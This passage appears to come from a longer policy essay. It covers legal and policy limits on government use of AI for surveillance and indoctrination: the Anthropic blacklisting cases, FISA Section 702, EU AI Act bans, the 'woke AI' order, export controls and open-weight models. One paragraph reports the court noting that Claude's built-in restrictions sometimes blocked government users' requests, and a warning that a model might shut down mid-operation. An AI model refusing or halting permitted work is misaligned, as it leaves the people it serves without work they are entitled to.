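In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and did not require it to accept Anthropic's limits.

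The D.C. Circuit's majority drew a different conclusion from the same events. On free speech, it reasoned that the Pentagon had kept giving Anthropic work during the company's years of campaigning for AI safety, and that Hegseth acted only after Anthropic rejected the contract term, as quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). On the statute, the majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

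Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May. She reasoned that because the statute lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", the word covers only deliberate subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to choose between obeying the secretary and being designated a security threat.

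On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands unless the court reverses this ruling too.

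### What a supplier's terms are worth

The Pentagon's supporters have a serious objection to letting a supplier of critical AI reserve control over lawful military uses, which Thayer (2026) raises in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute. Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can a government. If every supplier kept its own list of forbidden missions, a few executives would gain influence over the armed forces, which should also worry people who want power to stay distributed.

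"Lawful" covers a great deal. Open Magazine's *AI, Arms & the First Amendment* (2026) points out that a use may be lawful only because the law does not yet address it. In his February statement, Amodei gave the example that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could combine such records into a detailed account of almost anyone's life, and a contract for all lawful uses would permit this.

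Anthropic's terms did little to prevent this either. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with it within hours of the break. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". The Pentagon has since reportedly signed agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. A limit that binds only one of several competing suppliers changes which model the government uses more than it changes what the government does. Because Anthropic's two limits were only written terms, the company could not see or stop a breach.

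Refusals trained into the model are harder to ignore, because they stay in the model when it runs on a closed network. But they also give a government better grounds for excluding the supplier. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the D.C. Circuit noted built-in restrictions had more than once kept Claude from doing what government users asked. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Under the majority's reading of the statute, a more effective limit makes the supplier look like a greater risk.

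Refusing was also expensive. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company estimates its lost business at billions of dollars. Few competitors will want to refuse while the ruling stands.

The refusal did at least show the public and Congress what the Pentagon wanted permission to do. A supplier's terms can give legislators time to act, but the terms would last only if several leading suppliers insisted on them together and the law protected those suppliers from reprisals.

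### Section 702 and bought data

Congress could set the same limits by statute, which would bind every agency regardless of which AI model it used. In his January essay, Amodei supported new civil liberties laws against AI-powered abuses, and possibly a constitutional amendment. The struggle over an older surveillance power gives some idea of the prospects for such laws.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies require communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. They also collect messages between those targets and Americans, which the FBI can search without a warrant.

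The Section 702 authority lapsed on June 12, 2026, because Congress did not renew it. CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that an uproar over Bill Pulte, the choice for acting director of national intelligence, threatened the final vote in the House. Collection continued after the lapse because a special court approves the program for a year at a time, and the law lets each approval run its full term. The court gave its latest approval in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until March 17, 2027.

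In November, the director of national intelligence, the attorney general and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the authority. They warned that delay would endanger lives, and the government says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the program. Supporters want to add it to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass, before the newly elected Congress takes office in January. Baratta (2026) notes in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that the new Democratic majority would probably reform the program. Its supporters therefore have a reason to hurry, while its critics would probably benefit from waiting until 2027, as privacy groups have asked Congress to do.

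The dispute does not follow party lines. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, are pushing to renew the powers in the outgoing Congress. More than 25 civil society groups have asked Congress to keep the renewal out of the defense bill and to require a warrant or other court order before anyone searches Americans' messages. Negotiators had not settled the question by November 18.

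Limits can reduce these searches even without a warrant rule. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures into law. They rose to 7,413 in 2025. But the FBI still approves its own searches, so a director who wanted more would meet little outside resistance.

A warrant rule would also need wording that covers AI. The current dispute is about officers who look up a particular American. A language model that summarized the whole database might describe thousands of Americans without anyone searching for them by name. Unless the law counted that as a search, the number of recorded searches could fall while the government learned more. And the rule the civil society groups want would protect only Americans, not the foreigners whose messages the program is meant to collect.

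The data-broker loophole is a separate gap. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. Agencies can often avoid this requirement by buying location data from brokers, who get it from apps and advertisers. The House passed a bill to stop these purchases in April 2024, by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The civil society groups asked for a ban again in November.

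Closing this loophole may be worth more to defenders of distributed power than limiting any one AI system. It would keep the same data from every system, and it would be fairly easy to enforce because agencies keep records of their purchases, which inspectors general and congressional committees can request. The House vote also suggests that such a law could pass.

Because the Section 702 authority had an expiry date, its critics could end it without a majority if there was enough disagreement to prevent renewal. An expiry date on police use of AI would give later critics the same advantage, though it should also end any collection already under way.

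### Europe's bans and their exceptions

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned several practices since February 2, 2025.

| Banned practice | Main exceptions or conditions |
|---|---|
| Live face recognition by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorist threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes |
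| Scoring people on their behavior or character | Applies only if the score leads to unrelated or disproportionate bad treatment |
| Predicting crimes from a person's profile alone | Police may use AI to support a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
| Collecting face images in bulk from the internet or security cameras to build a database | None |
| Inferring political opinions or religion from biometric data | Labeling or filtering data that police obtained lawfully |
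| Manipulative or deceptive techniques | Applies only if they distort a person's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm |

To use live face recognition under an exception, police need a national law that allows it and approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours. The police van at Jantar Mantar in Delhi, which scanned a whole crowd, would have been very hard to justify under these rules.

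Police who film the crowd and search the footage a week later face weaker rules, though being identified that afternoon or the following week makes little difference to someone deciding whether to join a march. The act treats searching the footage later as a high-risk use that generally needs approval within 48 hours, and it exempts the first identification of a suspect when evidence links the person to the crime. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

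The act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes. A government that wants to watch its opponents can try to use this exemption by describing them as a security threat.

Hungary was an early test of the EU's AI Act. In March 2025, its parliament prohibited Pride marches and allowed police to identify participants by face recognition. Rights groups argued that this breached the act, while the government could reply that matching photographs afterward was not live identification. A huge crowd still marched in Budapest that June, and police decided not to fine the participants. The crowd's size and the city's support for the march seem to have protected people at least as much as the act did.

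Enforcement is weakest against the state. A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, but each member country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. National authorities also do most of the supervision. If a country's ruler controls them, the remaining checks are the Commission, which can take the country to the EU's highest court, and judges willing to apply EU law.

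Even with these gaps, the bans give citizens and journalists a rule to cite in court, and people in India have no such rule. A government must either obey the rule or break it publicly. The bans also bind police regardless of which company's model they use.

The manipulation ban is the only one that directly concerns assistants, and it would seldom apply to political slant. Someone would have to show that an assistant had led people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm was likely to result. Covert argument barely changed opinions in the eight-week American experiment, and nobody could trace so small an effect to a particular user's vote. The act separately classifies AI intended to influence elections as high-risk, but a ruler would describe the national chatbot as a general information service.

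A less prominent rule, in force since August 2025, may help more. It requires developers of new general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of the content they trained on. The summary will not reveal every copied article from a state newspaper, but auditors can use it as a starting point.

### The order against "woke AI"

The United States has done the most to directly regulate the politics of assistants, using government purchasing. In July 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

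In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. Contracts must include the two principles, and a supplier that breaks them and does not fix the problem must pay for removing its model.

The order's defenders have a good case. Civil servants increasingly use these models to draft letters, summarize evidence and prepare decisions, so a hidden slant could affect people who never chose to use the model. The order cites a real failure in which Google's image generator changed the race of historical figures such as popes and America's founders. It does not regulate what companies sell to buyers outside the government. Suppliers can comply by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results, and the order directs the budget office to leave them some latitude. Its neutrality principle also resembles the narrow rule that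 might stop a ruler from secretly slanting an assistant, since both target judgments that developers build in without telling users.

But the order also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion, which it calls a destructive ideology that includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that explained the research on unconscious bias fairly might therefore look slanted to one official and accurate to another. The officials making that judgment work for a president with strong views on the matter. A later president could sign a new order that replaces these concepts with others.

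The main objection to any law on the neutrality of assistants is that enforcing it requires giving the state the power to decide which answers are biased, and a ruler who wants a favorable assistant would want exactly that power. China's rules are also written in terms of accuracy and protecting the public. The purchasing limit may not contain the problem either, because a company that builds one model for all its customers has a reason to satisfy its largest ones.

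The Anthropic dispute shows how quickly the government can use its purchasing power to punish a company. Trump's February post called Anthropic a "woke company", and several agencies cut off Claude within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, said it was rejecting attempts to politicize national security work. None of this required the 2025 order. Lin later blocked the ban, but the next company to receive a complaint about its model's politics will know that agencies cut off Anthropic.

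American free-speech law blocks most broader rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court's majority wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not settled whether the same protection covers an AI assistant's answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. If higher courts agree, legislatures will have more room to regulate assistants, including any legislature that a ruler controls.

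Disclosure rules are legally safer, but courts could still strike them down. In 2024, a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they handled hate speech and misinformation. A law requiring AI companies to publish their system prompts might fare better in court because it would demand less opinion from them.

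The limit with the strongest legal basis would restrict officials instead of companies. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike. A statute could extend this by requiring officials to publish any request to change what an assistant tells the public about the government. Judges would only have to decide whether an official had made such a request, not define neutrality. The rule would not cover an owner who voluntarily slants an assistant to please a president. The First Amendment also does not prevent the government from running its own slanted assistant, because courts generally let a government express its own views. Congress would need to pass a separate rule to prevent that.

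### States that buy their technology abroad

Governments that import cameras and AI depend on decisions made in other countries. Democracies have used this leverage mostly to restrict surveillance equipment, with limited results.

Since 2021, EU companies have needed permission to export surveillance technology that isn't on the EU's export control list if the authorities warn them that the buyer may use it for internal repression. But the rule covers only items specially designed for covert surveillance, such as tools for extracting data from phones. It may not cover a visible camera on a lamppost, even if software identifies everyone who walks past.

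The United States has concentrated on Chinese suppliers. In 2019 it put Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime and others on a trade blacklist over their role in Xinjiang. The blacklist restricts what Americans can sell to these companies, but not what the companies can sell to other governments. China has not joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on exports of this kind. A government that cannot buy a system from Germany or the United States can usually buy one from China.

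Controls on components can restrict some of those sales. In December 2022, the United States blacklisted Tiandy, a Chinese camera maker, partly for helping Iran's Revolutionary Guard obtain American products. Intel, whose processors Tiandy had used in its video recorders, stopped supplying it. That made Tiandy's products harder to build, but Iran still installed cameras to enforce its dress code. Export controls therefore seem more likely to delay surveillance and raise its price than to prevent it.

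Outsiders have a better chance with assistants in these countries, because they do not have to take anything away. A national chatbot has to compete with foreign ones unless the government blocks them, and people in the country can check within minutes whether a foreign assistant still loads. A democracy that sells chips or builds datacenters abroad could therefore make continued access to foreign assistants a condition of the deal. This would be much easier to verify than a promise not to use the chips for surveillance, although a ruler who valued the national chatbot highly might choose another supplier.

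American companies also keep their assistants out of several autocracies, including Russia and Iran, because of sanctions, legal risk or security concerns. This leaves the national assistant with less competition. In 2022, the United States relaxed its Iran sanctions to let companies offer Iranians more communication tools and cloud services. A similar exemption that clearly covered AI assistants would not need the Iranian government's agreement, though that government could still block the assistants.

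Access may not be enough, since most of the Beijing students ignored foreign news until researchers encouraged them to read it. But people use assistants for homework and office work as well as news, so a useful foreign assistant might attract users who would never look for a foreign newspaper, though nobody has tested this.

### What outsiders can still affect in China

China makes its own cameras, assistants and most of the software that connects them, so other countries have much less leverage there. They can restrict exports of advanced chips, which may slow the training of the most capable models, but current surveillance does not depend on those models. A few dozen chips might be enough to read millions of people's messages, and no export control could keep out so small a number.

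Text is harder for Beijing to control. Foreign models learn about China partly from copies of state media, and outsiders can reduce the share of that material in training data without anyone's permission. Independent broadcasters could let AI crawlers read their Chinese, Uyghur and Tibetan archives. Foundations could pay for more reporting in languages with little independent text, and developers could remove near-copies of scripted articles before training. These measures are cheap and would improve the answers that Chinese speakers abroad receive. They would help less inside China, where developers filter their training data and the authorities block foreign assistants.

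None of these measures would directly affect the police systems. For someone who wants to help people in China, limiting indoctrination is therefore easier to achieve than limiting repression, even if repression is the greater threat.

### Models that anyone can download

Many developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and change the models. This weakens limits on both indoctrination and repression, because a government with a copy does not need the developer's cooperation.

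A government that has downloaded an open-weight model could retrain it on official articles for use as the national assistant, or run it on intercepted messages, without a contract, monitoring or the risk that the supplier will withdraw. By 2024, researchers with links to the Chinese army had used one of Meta's Llama models to build a tool for military intelligence. Meta could object because its license prohibited military use, but it could not take the model back.

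Published models greatly reduce the value of supplier terms. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refused to help with mass surveillance, an agency could still use a published model. That model might be less capable, but sorting messages does not require the best one. Chip controls also lose some of their value, because a government can skip the expense of training and needs only enough chips to run the model.

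Laws that restrict the user work better when agencies can download models. Europe's ban on live face recognition applies to the police whether they buy a model, build one or download it, and a warrant rule applies to any software an agency uses to read messages. This gives democracies another reason to regulate what agencies do instead of relying on their suppliers.

A developer could still decline to publish a model, but only before its release, and developers in several countries would have to do the same. Chinese companies publish some of the most widely used models, so an American rule against publication would leave those available and give users fewer models without Chinese censorship.

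That choice has some value for people living under censorship. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions Beijing forbids. If a model is small enough to run on a laptop, someone can copy it onto a memory stick and use it without an internet connection, so no company or government sees the questions.

China's block on the model-sharing site Hugging Face makes such models harder to obtain, and most people are unlikely to install one when the official assistant is already on their phones. The government can also punish people it catches with a forbidden model, and surveillance of devices and online traffic makes those people easier to find.
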